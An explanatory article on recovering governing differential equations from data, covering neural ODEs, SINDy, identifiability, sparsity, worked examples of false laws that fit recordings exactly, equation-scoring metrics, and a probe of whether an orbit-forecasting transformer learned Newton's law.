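# Why accurate forecasts do not show that a model has learned the true dynamical laws, and what sparsity adds

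## Background: learning a differential equation from recordings

Many systems change continuously over time, such as an animal population, the amount of a drug in the body, or a swinging pendulum. Scientists describe them with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity is changing at any moment. For most of the history of science, people worked these equations out by hand from theory and experiment. More recently, researchers have tried to get computers to find them from recordings of the system, often by training a neural network to reproduce the recordings. A network can reproduce the recordings and forecast well while containing the wrong equations, because different equations can sometimes produce the same recording.

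### States, trajectories and the vector field

The usual small example is the predator–prey model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently in the early twentieth century. Peters, Bauer and Pfister (2020), in *Causal models for dynamical systems*, write it with three rates:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k_1 A - k_2 AB, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = k_2 AB - k_3 B$$

$A$ is the amount of prey and $B$ the amount of predators, in arbitrary units. Prey breed at rate $k_1$, predators die at rate $k_3$, and $k_2$ sets how fast meetings between the two turn prey into predators. With $k_1 = 0.1$, $k_2 = k_3 = 0.05$, and starting values $A = 1$ and $B = 1.5$, the first equation gives $0.1 - 0.075 = 0.025$ and the second gives $0.075 - 0.075 = 0$, so prey are increasing at 0.025 per unit of time and predators are holding steady. A moment later there are slightly more prey to eat, and the predators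 start increasing too. Eventually there are enough predators to make the prey decline, and the two populations cycle.

The shorthand for any such system is $dx/dt = f(x)$. The state $x$ lists the current value of every variable, here the pair $(A, B)$. The function $f$ takes a state and returns the rate of change of every variable. Mathematicians call it a vector field, because one can draw it as an arrow at every point of the plane with axes $A$ and $B$. At $(1, 1.5)$ the arrow points towards more prey and has length 0.025. At $(1, 2)$ it has length zero, so populations that start there stay there. "The law" and "the governing equations" both mean this function $f$.

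A trajectory is the path of states that the system follows from one starting state, its initial condition. It passes through only a small part of the region where the vector field is defined. The predator–prey trajectory above is a single closed loop, while the field also has an arrow at every point off the loop.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Solving a known equation is the forward problem. Given $f$ and an initial condition, a computer works out the rate of change, moves the state a small step $h$ in that direction, works out the rate at the new state, and carries on:

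$$x(t+h) \approx x(t) + h\,f(x(t))$$

Modern solvers take more sophisticated steps and estimate the error as they go, but the idea is the same. As long as $f$ does not vary too abruptly, the Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees that exactly one trajectory starts from each initial condition.

The inverse problem is to find $f$ from recorded trajectories. At least one $f$ must fit, since something generated the data, but Aliee, Theis and Kilbertus point out in *Beyond Predictions in Neural ODEs* that there may be more than one.

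This need not matter to someone who only wants to forecast a system that nobody will disturb. The main reason to want the law itself is to predict how a system responds to disturbances, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, illustrate with Kepler and Newton. Kepler fitted ellipses to the best planetary data of the time, which described the orbits well but did not predict how a planet would respond to a push. Newton's law did, and engineers could use it to land a spacecraft on the moon. Controlling a system also requires knowing how it responds to inputs that may never have occurred in the recordings. Sometimes researchers want the equations themselves. A biologist who records the activity of genes in developing blood cells mostly wants to know which genes regulate which others, and a good forecast of the activity levels is not enough to establish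 that.

### Training a neural ODE

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) proposed the neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, whose vector field is a neural network. We write the network as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable numbers (weights and biases).

Training starts from a guess: the initial $\theta$ is random, so the first vector field is arbitrary. A solver begins at the recorded initial state and integrates this guess forward, which gives a predicted trajectory $\hat{x}_\theta(t)$. The training program then compares the prediction with the recording at the $N$ times $t_1, \dots, t_N$ for which there is data, usually by the mean squared error

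$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{x}_\theta(t_i) - x(t_i) \rVert^2$$

The computer calculates how $L$ would respond to a small change in each weight, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers $L$, and runs the solver again. It repeats these steps until the error stops falling. Calculating the response to each weight is awkward because the prediction comes out of a long chain of solver steps. Chen and colleagues do it by solving a second differential equation backwards in time, so the computer doesn't have to store every intermediate step.

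The error $L$ compares predicted states with recorded states. In most applications nobody has measured the true rates of change, so we cannot compare $f_\theta$ with $f$ directly. The solver also evaluates the network only at states on or near the predicted path, so the network's outputs elsewhere do not affect the error.

A different approach is to list candidate terms, such as $A$, $B$, $A^2$ and $AB$, and pick the few whose weighted sum best matches the rates of change. The best-known method of this kind is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton and colleagues introduced.

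### Four forecast tests

Forecast error is the gap between predicted and recorded states, and the number means little without the data behind it. Four kinds of test data are common, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. The training stretch. The model starts from the recorded initial state and predicts the period it trained on.
2. Later times. The start is the same, but the prediction runs on past the end of the training data.
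3. New starting states. The system is the same, but it sets out from an initial condition that the training data do not contain.
4. Interventions. Somebody changes the system from outside and the model has to predict what happens next.

Forecasting later times can be an easy test. The predator–prey system repeats its loop forever, so later times bring no new states, and a model that is right on the loop but wrong everywhere else will pass. Forecasting later times is a more useful test for systems that settle down. In *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs* (2026), the comparison models settled at equilibria displaced from the true ones, and their error was the same at time 100 as at time 30.

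Testing from new starting states tends to expose many more errors. *ODEFormer* (d'Ascoli, Becker and colleagues, 2023) compared methods that infer an explicit equation from a single trajectory, using 63 known systems with two initial conditions each. A prediction counted as accurate if it explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the true trajectory. For every method, the share of accurate predictions fell by about half when the equation was tested from the other initial condition instead of the original one.

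Neural ODEs show the same pattern. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, trained one with 1,362 parameters on a single trajectory of a damped oscillator. Its errors on the two variables were 7 and 8 percent on the training stretch and about 12 and 14 percent from a new starting state, where the predicted oscillations were also too short. A network with 32 parameters had errors below 1 percent on the training stretch and around 4 percent from the new starting state. The two networks had different training procedures, so the comparison does not show that size alone made the difference.

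The difficulty of this test depends on where the new state lies. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model neuron that either fires repeatedly or stays at rest, depending on where it starts. Recordings of the firing state alone give little information about the resting one.

Interventions come in two kinds. A variable intervention holds one variable at a fixed value, overriding its equation. If a wildlife manager keeps the predators at $B = 1$ by culling and reintroduction, the prey equation becomes $dA/dt = 0.1A - 0.05A = 0.05A$, and the prey, which used to cycle, grow exponentially. A system intervention replaces one or more of the equations or changes the numbers in them. If disease halves the prey's breeding rate to $k_1 = 0.05$, the prey decline at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time at the state $(1,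 2)$, which used to be an equilibrium. In a system of masses and springs, clamping one mass in place is a variable intervention and stiffening a spring is a system intervention.

Peters and colleagues also count resetting the starting value as an intervention, so the third test is a mild case of the fourth. They stress that two models can match on everything observed in the undisturbed system and still predict different effects of interventions. Predicting the effect of changed parameters remains hard in practice. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) call prediction beyond the observed regimes "essentially unresolved", although they report real improvements from restricting how a parameter can influence the model.

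### Identifiability and the dependency graph

Whether $f$ can be recovered from a recording depends partly on the candidate class, which is the set of vector fields that the learner allows, such as all linear ones or all continuous ones. A law is identifiable from a noise-free recording, relative to a candidate class, if no other member of the class fits the recording exactly. *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus, 2025) states this for linear systems $dx/dt = Mx$, where $M$ is a square matrix of coefficients. $M$ is identifiable from the trajectory $x$ within a class $\Omega$ if $\Omega$ contains no other matrix $M'$ with $dx/dt = M'x$ all along the trajectory.

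Whether a recording identifies a law depends on the class of candidate laws. For example, a population that follows $dx/dt = 0.1x$ grows from 1 to about 2.7 in ten time units. If the candidates are all laws of the form $dx/dt = ax$, only $a = 0.1$ fits a recording of this growth, so the law is identifiable. If the candidates are all laws $dx/dt = f(x)$ with $f$ continuous, the recording determines $f$ between 1 and 2.7 but nowhere else, so the law is not identifiable. No training algorithm can remove this ambiguity, although one may happen to choose the right candidate.

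Some authors use "identifiable" in a looser sense. *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models* (Loman, Browning and Baker, 2026) studies structural identifiability, which assumes unlimited noise-free data, and proves that a neural ODE is identifiable in this sense exactly when the data include every variable. This is consistent with the example of the growing population, because unlimited data can include trajectories from every starting state, which together reveal the rate of change everywhere, whereas one recording reveals it only along one path. Practical identifiability concerns how reliably one can estimate a model from finite, noisy data.

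Scientists often care less about the exact form of $f$ than about which variables influence which. The dependency graph records these influences, with an arrow from variable $j$ to variable $i$ if $x_j$ enters the equation for the rate of change of $x_i$. This means that changing $x_j$ while holding the other variables fixed would change that rate for at least some of their values. The predator–prey graph has all four possible arrows, since each species affects its own rate of change and the other's. The graph follows from $f$, but different choices of $f$ can have the same graph.

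### Three kinds of sparsity

A sparse model is one in which most of the possible parts are absent. Researchers mean at least three things by this, and a drug passing from the gut to the blood to the urine is enough to tell them apart. Let $G$, $B$ and $U$ be the amounts in each place:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = -aG, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = aG - bB, \qquad \frac{dU}{dt} = bB$$

The dependency graph has four arrows out of a possible nine: $G \to G$, $G \to B$, $B \to B$ and $B \to U$.

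Weight sparsity means that most of a network's weights are exactly zero. A network with three inputs, one hidden layer of 20 units and three outputs has 120 weights, not counting biases. Suppose all of them are zero except the six that connect one hidden unit to the three inputs and three outputs. Then 95 percent of the weights are zero, but every output can still depend on every input through that unit, so the network can have all nine arrows from inputs to outputs.

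Feature sparsity means that each output depends on few input variables. The same network has this property if seven hidden units serve the gut equation and take input only from $G$, seven serve the blood equation and take input from $G$ and $B$, and six serve the urine equation and take input only from $B$. The network then has 47 non-zero weights, almost eight times as many as before, but only the four correct arrows are possible. Aliee, Richter and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of sparsity for neural ODEs in *Sparsity in Continuous-Depth Neural Networks*. Ordinary training does not produce feature sparsity by itself, so researchers add penalties for using many inputs.

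A written equation has term sparsity if it uses few terms from a list of candidates. For three variables, the constant, the variables, their squares and their pairwise products make a list of ten candidates. The three drug equations therefore have thirty possible terms, of which the true law uses four. Term sparsity and feature sparsity often occur together, but an equation can have either without the other. For example, the single term $GBU$ involves all three variables, while a ten-term polynomial in $G$ involves only one.

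In the literature on learned differential equations, a feature is an input variable, such as the amount of drug in the blood. In work on language models, "feature" usually refers to a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to some concept, and "sparse features" means that only a few such directions are active for any given piece of text.

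## How a wrong law can fit the data exactly

As in the example of the growing population, a recording determines the vector field $f$ only at the states the system visited. If another vector field $g$ equals $f$ at all of those states, the recorded trajectory also satisfies $dx/dt = g(x)$. Integrating $g$ from the recorded initial state then reproduces the whole recording with exactly zero forecast error.

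If a nonzero function $h$ equals zero at every visited state, the rival law $f + h$ fits the recording as well as $f$ does. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) gives a criterion for ruling out such rivals. If sums and differences of candidate laws are also candidates, a law is identifiable exactly when the zero function is the only candidate that equals zero at every visited state.

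### Two quantities that decay together

Let the true law be $dx/dt = -x$, $dy/dt = -y$, and start the system at $(1, 1)$. Both quantities equal $e^{-t}$, so $x = y$ throughout the recording. Now consider every linear law

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + by, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cx + dy$$

Because $x = y$ on the path, the first equation reduces to $dx/dt = (a + b)x$, which matches the recording whenever $a + b = -1$. Likewise, the second matches whenever $c + d = -1$. So every matrix whose rows each sum to $-1$ fits with zero error, and there are infinitely many. One gives $dx/dt = -y$, $dy/dt = -x$, where each quantity's rate of change depends only on the other. Aliee and colleagues used this example with the signs reversed, so that both quantities grow, to prove that a linear law cannot always be identified from one trajectory.

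A preference for sparse laws does not determine which law is correct either. Each row must sum to $-1$, so it needs at least one non-zero entry. The matrix therefore needs at least two, and four matrices have exactly two. The table lists these four, along with a law that uses all four entries. All five fit the recording from $(1, 1)$ perfectly, and the last column gives their predictions from a new starting state, $(1, 0)$.

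| Law | Non-zero entries | Predicted $(x, y)$ at $t = 3$, starting from $(1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $dx/dt = -x$, $dy/dt = -y$ (true) | 2 | $(0.05,\ 0)$ |
| $dx/dt = -y$, $dy/dt = -x$ | 2 | $(10.07,\ -10.02)$ |
| $dx/dt = -x$, $dy/dt = -x$ | 2 | $(0.05,\ -0.95)$ |
| $dx/dt = -y$, $dy/dt = -y$ | 2 | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| $dx/dt = dy/dt = -0.5x - 0.5y$ | 4 | $(0.52,\ -0.48)$ |

Under the true law, $x$ decays and $y$ stays at zero. Under the law in the second row, the solution is $(\cosh t, -\sinh t)$, which grows without limit. The four sparse laws have four different dependency graphs, so the recording does not even determine which variable influences which.

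Training programs usually penalise the sum of the absolute values of the entries instead of the number of nonzero entries, because a count does not change smoothly as the entries change. That sum is 2 for all five laws in the table, and for every other matrix in the family without a positive entry, so infinitely many laws tie. A penalty on the squares of the entries has a single minimum, at the last law in the table, which is wrong and has every possible arrow.

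### A planet on a circular orbit

In the decay example, the candidate laws are equally sparse. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) gives a physical example in which sparsity favours the wrong law. Under Newton's law, the Sun accelerates a planet at distance $r$ towards itself at the rate $GM/r^2$, where $M$ is the Sun's mass and $G$ the gravitational constant. Under a linear spring law, the acceleration is $kr$. If $k = GM/r_0^3$, both laws give $GM/r_0^2$ at the distance $r_0$. A planet on a circular orbit of radius $r_0$ always stays at that distance, so the spring law reproduces its motion exactly, including the period $T$.

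The two laws disagree at every other radius. Under gravity, a circular orbit at four times the radius has a period of $4^{3/2}\,T = 8T$. Under the spring law every orbit has period $T$, because the period depends only on $k$. If we start a planet at $4r_0$ with the right speed for a circular orbit under gravity, the spring law gives an acceleration 64 times too large. It predicts a narrow ellipse centred on the Sun, with a closest approach of $r_0/2$.

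The spring law is also sparser than gravity. The planet's state consists of its position $(x, y)$ and its velocity. Gravity's pull in the $x$ direction depends on both $x$ and $y$, because the distance to the Sun does, while the spring's pull in that direction is just $-kx$. The dependency graph therefore has six arrows under gravity and four under the spring law. A learner that minimizes the number of input variables would return the spring law.

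### One travelling wave, two wave equations

The same thing happens with waves. Here the state is a whole profile $u$, the height of the water at every position $x$, and the law gives the rate of change of the height at each position. Write $u_t$ for that rate, $u_x$ for the slope of the profile and $u_{xxx}$ for its third derivative in $x$. The Korteweg–de Vries equation, a standard model of long waves in shallow water, is

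$$u_t = -6uu_x - u_{xxx}$$

The Korteweg–de Vries equation, $u_t + 6uu_x + u_{xxx} = 0$, has solutions called solitons, single humps that travel without changing shape. A soliton with speed $c$ has height $c/2$, so taller ones move faster. Under the one-way wave equation, $u_t = -cu_x$, any profile travels at speed $c$ without changing shape. For a single soliton, $6uu_x + u_{xxx}$ equals $cu_x$ at every position and time, so a recording of one soliton fits both equations exactly.

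Rudy, Brunton and colleagues pointed out this ambiguity in *Data-driven discovery of partial differential equations* (2016), which extended SINDy to equations of this type. They noted that a search for the fewest terms would select the one-way wave equation, which has one term on the right instead of two. *Discover governing differential equations from evolving systems* (2023) reports this outcome. Its method, applied separately to solitons with speeds of 5 and 1, returned a one-way wave equation for each, with a different value of $c$.

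Two solitons of different heights remove the ambiguity, because no single $c$ fits both, and Rudy and colleagues recovered the Korteweg–de Vries equation this way. In *Discovering PDEs from Multiple Experiments* (2021), however, a neural-network method had to find a single set of terms for two recordings, one of a single soliton and one of two solitons. It returned $u_t = -0.083u_x - 5.9uu_x - 0.99u_{xxx}$, which is close to the true law but has a spurious $u_x$ term. On data outside the training set, the error with shared terms was only about 1 percent higher than when the method chose terms for each recording separately.

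Morina, Scholl and Holler (2026), in *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data*, trained a network on the wave $u = e^{x - t}$. The slope of this wave equals its height everywhere, so any law $u_t = a_1 u + a_2 u_x$ with $a_1 + a_2 = -1$ fits the data exactly. The network returned $-0.982u - 0.016u_x$. These coefficients add up to $-0.998$, close to the required $-1$, but the data do not determine how the total splits between them. The learned law describes a profile that decays almost in place, while $u_t = -u_x$, which fits equally well, describes one that moves to the right.

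### Which forecast tests the false laws pass

Each of the three false laws has zero error during the training period and at all later times, because the true system never leaves the states where the false law and the true law agree.

| False law | Training stretch | Later times | New starting states | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $dx/dt = -y$, $dy/dt = -x$ | passes | passes | passes if $x = y$ at the start, otherwise fails | fails if $x$ is held at 1 |
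| Linear spring | passes | passes | passes elsewhere on the same orbit, fails at other distances | fails if the planet is confined to a straight rail |
| One-way wave | passes | passes | passes for the same soliton starting elsewhere, fails for other heights | fails if half the wave is removed |

Ten more recordings of the decaying system that start at $(2, 2)$, $(3, 3)$ and so on would therefore not rule out any law in the family.

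If $x$ is held at 1, $y$ decays towards zero under the true law, but under the false law it falls at a constant rate of 1 and turns negative after one unit of time. If the planet is put on a straight rail whose nearest point to the Sun is at distance $r_0$, and released at distance $2r_0$ from the Sun, its acceleration along the rail under the spring law is eight times the true one. If the soliton's height is halved at every point, the Korteweg–de Vries equation predicts a smaller, slower wave and a train of ripples, while the one-way wave equation predicts that the flattened hump carries on at its old speed. Some interventions don't distinguish the true law from the false one. For example, doubling $x$ and $y$ together keeps them equal, so the false law still predicts correctly.

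The false law passes at later times only if the forecast starts from exactly the right state. Under the law $dx/dt = -y$, $dy/dt = -x$, the difference $x - y$ grows like $e^t$, so an error of one millionth in the starting value of $x$ becomes an error of more than 1 in $x - y$ by $t = 14$. Under the spring law, a small error in the planet's starting state stays small. Long forecasts may therefore happen to expose some false laws, but not reliably. False laws can also pass outside textbook examples. Gallo and colleagues obtained equations for a simulated weather model that contained none of the true terms but predicted held-out data perfectly.

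### Laws that are nearly right on the path

A learned law is seldom exactly right even on the path, so it matters how much a small error in the vector field affects the forecast. Suppose that $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state in a region that contains both trajectories. Suppose also that $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that its values at two states differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. Start both laws from the same state and let $d(t)$ be the distance between the two trajectories. At the predicted state, $g$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. In addition, the predicted state is at distance $d$ from the true one, so $f$ itself differs between the two states by at most $Ld$. The gap therefore grows at a rate of at most $\varepsilon + Ld$, which gives

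$$d(t) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{L}\left(e^{Lt} - 1\right)$$

*Numerical Aspects for Approximating Governing Equations Using Data* (Wu and Xiu, 2018) proves a bound of this form for learned equations. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, the forecast error is at most 0.017 at $t = 1$, 0.19 at $t = 3$ and 1.5 at $t = 5$. So a small error in the vector field guarantees a good short-term forecast, but the bound on the forecast error grows exponentially with time.

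The bound gives the worst-case error. If the true law is $dx/dt = x$ and the learned one is $dx/dt = x + 0.01$, the error equals the bound. If the true law is $dx/dt = -x$ and the learned one is $dx/dt = -x + 0.01$, $\varepsilon$ and $L$ are the same, but the error never reaches 0.01.

A small forecast error does not guarantee a small error in the vector field. The examples above show this for points away from the path. The laws $dx/dt = -x$, $dy/dt = -y$ and $dx/dt = -y$, $dy/dt = -x$ give identical forecasts from $(1, 1)$, but at $(1, 0)$ their rates of change differ by 1.4, which is more than the true rate there.

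The converse can fail on the path too. Let the true law be $dx/dt = 1$ and the learned one

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5\sin(1000x)}$$

The learned rate swings between 0.67 and 2, sometimes reaching double the true rate. The swings are so rapid that they cancel out almost at once, so starting from $x = 0$ the predicted position is never wrong by more than 0.001. With measurements less precise than that, the fit would look perfect. To exclude such laws, we must assume a limit on how quickly $f$ can vary from one state to the next, which makes the candidate class smaller.

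Real orbits are not perfect circles, so data can separate the two laws, but only weakly when the orbit is nearly circular. Gallo and colleagues show that if the planet's distance stays within a fraction $\delta$ of $r_0$, the accelerations under gravity and the spring law differ by at most about $3\delta$ of the gravitational value. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies by 1.7 percent either side of its average, so its accelerations under the two laws always agree to within about 5 percent. The number of equally noisy measurements needed to separate the laws grows as $1/\delta^2$, so an orbit half as eccentric needs four times as many. Very precise data on the Earth would be enough, because the spring-law orbit is an ellipse centred on the Sun, with two closest approaches per revolution instead of the one the Earth has.

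### Overfitting and failed optimisation

An overfitted model has learned the noise or other chance features of a limited sample. Its error is low on the training data and higher on fresh recordings made under the same conditions, and training on enough such recordings removes the problem. The false laws above also have zero error on fresh recordings of the same kind.

Optimisation fails when training stops at a law that fits the data worse than another candidate would. The usual sign is a training error that stays high or varies a lot between runs. Morina and colleagues saw this in a simulated model of transport across a membrane, where one equation contains the term $v/(1 + u)$. The best runs identified the term, but others, which differed only in their random seed, got stuck on worse equations. More training runs or a better search can fix this, because the data favour the true law.

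A law may be identifiable even if the fitted equation does not improve with more data. Gallo and colleagues describe a case in which SINDy, with fixed settings, returned an imperfect equation no matter how many samples it had. With settings chosen from knowledge of the true coefficients, it recovered the exact equation from about 30 noise-free samples, so the data did contain enough information to identify the law.

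When the law is unidentifiable, neither more data of the same kind nor a better search helps. A million samples of the decaying system from $(1, 1)$ still satisfy $x = y$, and a perfect optimiser would find infinitely many laws with zero error. Measurement noise hides this problem. The noisy values of $x$ and $y$ are no longer exactly equal, so a least-squares fit has a unique solution even though the data have not determined the law. With many samples, equal noise in both variables and accurate rates of change, all four coefficients come out near $-0.5$, which is the dense, wrong law from the table. Gallo and colleagues point out that disturbances to the system itself are different from errors in measuring it. A random push that makes $x$ and $y$ unequal moves the system to states where the rival laws predict different motion, so how it moves next is evidence about which law is right.

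Deliberately adding a recording from a second starting state has the same effect. Along a trajectory from $(1, 0)$, $y$ stays at zero, so the recording gives $a = -1$ and $c = 0$. Since each row must sum to $-1$, $b = 0$ and $d = -1$, which leaves only the true law. Wu and Xiu recommend many very short recordings from scattered starting states over one long recording. Their example is a two-variable linear system with constant terms, in which any trajectory that starts on a certain line stays on it, so infinitely many linear systems fit such a trajectory. Ten short, noisy recordings from random starting states were enough to recover every coefficient to within 0.05.

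## Testing a trained model for the law and not only the forecast

To find out whether a method recovers laws, researchers usually test it on a system whose equations they know. If the method returns an equation, they can compare it with the known one term by term. A network that only forecasts gives them no equation to compare, so they have to infer what it has learned from its behaviour on other tasks.

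### Scoring a written equation

Tang, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *WeakIdent*, tested several equation-finding methods on $u_t = -u_x + 0.05u_{xx}$, which describes a substance that drifts along in a flow while slowly spreading out. The noise in the data was as large as the signal. Three of the results were:

| Method | Learned right-hand side | Recall | Precision | Coefficient error | Residual |
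|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeakIdent | $-1.008u_x + 0.050u_{xx}$ | 1 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.81 |
| Weak SINDy | $-1.030u_x + 0.106u_{xx} - 0.157(u^3)_{xx} + 0.072(u^6)_{xx}$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| RGG | $-0.875u_x - 0.00003u_{xxxx} + 44.7u^2 - 127.9u^3$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 135 | 0.95 |

Recall (the true positive rate) is the share of the true terms that the method found. Precision (the positive predictive value) is the share of the found terms that are true. The coefficient error is $\lVert c - c^*\rVert / \lVert c^*\rVert$, where $c^*$ lists the true coefficients of all candidate terms, most of them zero, and $c$ lists the learned ones.

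Weak SINDy, a variant of SINDy, estimated the spreading coefficient as 0.106, more than double its true value of 0.05. This barely affects the overall coefficient error because the coefficient is small. Tang and colleagues therefore also report the largest relative error in any one true coefficient, which is 1.13 here.

The residual is the mismatch between the equation and the noisy data, relative to the size of the data. A researcher can compute it without knowing the true law, but it is a poor guide to whether the equation is that law. A fourth method, IDENT, had a recall and precision of zero, yet its residual of 0.82 was slightly better than that of Weak SINDy, which had found both true terms.

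Recall and precision work the same way for the arrows of a dependency graph. Suppose a learner finds three of the four true arrows of the drug model, misses the one from blood to urine ($B \to U$) and adds a false one from gut to urine ($G \to U$). Its recall and precision are both 3/4. The Hamming distance between two graphs is the number of possible arrows on which they differ, which is 2 here: one missing and one spurious. (Some authors count a reversed arrow as one difference instead of two.)

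The Hamming distance means little without the number of true arrows. If 100 genes have 200 true arrows out of 10,000 possible ones, a learner that returns no arrows is right about 98 percent of the possible arrows, but its recall is zero. For a neural network, the scores also depend on a threshold for how weak a response counts as no arrow, because the network's outputs usually respond at least slightly to every input. A model can also recover the graph perfectly and still have the wrong law. For example, a force that falls off as $1/r$ has the same graph as gravity.

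Checking whether two formulas are the same is hard because software does not always reduce equal formulas, such as $(A+B)/D$ and $A/D + B/D$, to the same form. d'Ascoli and colleagues add that two formulas can differ by a term too small to matter, and they compare trajectories instead. Gallo and colleagues compare formulas symbolically but standardise them first. Their program multiplies out each expression, rounds constants within 0.001 of a simple fraction, and drops terms smaller than one millionth.

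They then compute a score, Soft F1, that gives partial credit for inaccurate coefficients. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of true terms and $\mathcal{D}$ the set of discovered terms. For each term $j$ in either set, with true coefficient $c^*_j$ and learned coefficient $c_j$ (zero if the term is absent), let

$$s_j = e^{-3\delta_j}, \qquad \delta_j = \frac{|c_j - c^*_j|}{|c_j| + |c^*_j|}$$

(The program adds $10^{-12}$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Soft precision $P$ is the average of $s_j$ over the discovered terms, soft recall $R$ is the average over the true terms, and

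$$\text{Soft F1} = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For a system of several equations, the score is the average over the equations.

Suppose the true prey equation is $dA/dt = 0.1A - 0.05AB$ and a method returns $0.1A - 0.025AB + 0.01B$. The coefficient of $A$ is exactly right, so its $s$ is 1. For $AB$, $\delta = 0.025/0.075 = 1/3$, so $s = e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. The term $B$ is spurious, so $\delta = 1$ and $s = e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. Then $P = (1 + 0.37 + 0.05)/3 = 0.47$, $R = (1 + 0.37)/2 = 0.68$, and Soft F1 is 0.56. The ordinary F1 score, which depends only on which terms are present, would be 0.8.

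Soft F1 also fails to distinguish small spurious terms from large ones. Any spurious term has $s \approx 0.05$, so adding $0.01B$ lowers the score as much as adding $10B$, although the smaller term harms the forecast much less.

### What a high R² allows

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{V}$$

where $E$ is the sum of the squared forecast errors and $V$ is the sum of the squared differences between the true values and their mean. A perfect forecast has $R^2 = 1$, and always predicting the mean gives 0. ODEFormer's benchmark counts an equation as accurate when $R^2$ exceeds 0.9. d'Ascoli and colleagues chose a cut-off because $R^2$ has no lower limit, so a single terrible forecast could dominate an average.

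An $R^2$ of 0.9 allows a typical error of 32 percent of the trajectory's standard deviation. A population that follows $dx/dt = 0.1x$ grows from 1 to 2.7 in ten time units. The wrong law $dx/dt = 0.15$ predicts straight-line growth from 1 to 2.5 and has an $R^2$ of 0.97 over the same period, but its Soft F1 is 0.05, the lowest score a non-empty equation can get. By time 50 it predicts a population of 8.5, when the true population is 148.

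Gallo and colleagues criticise ODEFormer's criterion for this reason. Their equations for the weather model contained none of the true terms and never had a Soft F1 above 0.16, yet $R^2$ on held-out data reached 1.00 for two of the five recordings of a small periodic cycle. ODEFormer's benchmark also tests equations from a new starting state, which catches many wrong ones. An equation that passes both tests may still be wrong, because even two trajectories cover only part of the state space.

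### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that forecasts orbits almost perfectly has learned Newton's law of gravitation. They used a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It predicts the next position from a sequence of past ones, so it contains no explicit vector field to compare with the true one.

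One study trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. The training data came from 10 million systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, whose orbits had shapes like those of known exoplanets. The simulations left out the planets' pull on each other. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 positions, recorded either weekly or every six months. The study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which turned every position into a pair of symbols, and trained the model to predict the next pair. On solar systems outside the training data, the model's $R^2$ was above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planet stays where it is.

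To test for the law, they devised what they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour some patterns over others when the data allow several. The idea is that if the transformer has learned Newtonian mechanics, it should rely on Newtonian quantities when it learns a new task from little data. The probe has five steps:

1. Choose the state on which the law acts. For a planet and its star in a plane, this is six numbers: two masses, a relative position and a relative velocity.
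2. Make 100 small datasets. Each pairs 100 orbits with a single number per orbit, which is some fixed weighted sum of the six state variables. The weights differ from one dataset to the next.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the transformer on each dataset, which means continuing its training for a short time on the new task. This gives 100 models.
4. Run all 100 models on the same held-out orbits.
5. For pairs of held-out orbits, measure how far apart the models' outputs are. Do the same for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state as its input, and compare the two.

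If the transformer extrapolated from the Newtonian state, pairs of orbits with similar outputs from the oracle would also have similar outputs from the transformer. But the transformer often gave different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state, and it also gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet directly. With the true force at 1 percent of the positions in our own solar system, its predictions for the other positions were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated star–planet pairs, and took five random samples of 1,000 predictions each from pairs held out for testing. A program searched for the formula that best fitted each sample, using the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$. Newton's law is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$. The program returned:

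| Sample | Fitted formula for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)} + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. When the same program fitted the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times. A second transformer, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, gave $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, in which the force at least weakens with distance.

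Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five samples come from one fine-tuned model, and the program always returns some formula, even if the predictions follow no rule. If the program were only fitting scatter in the predictions, we would expect five unrelated formulas. The result does show that no simple function of mass and distance describes the model's predictions.

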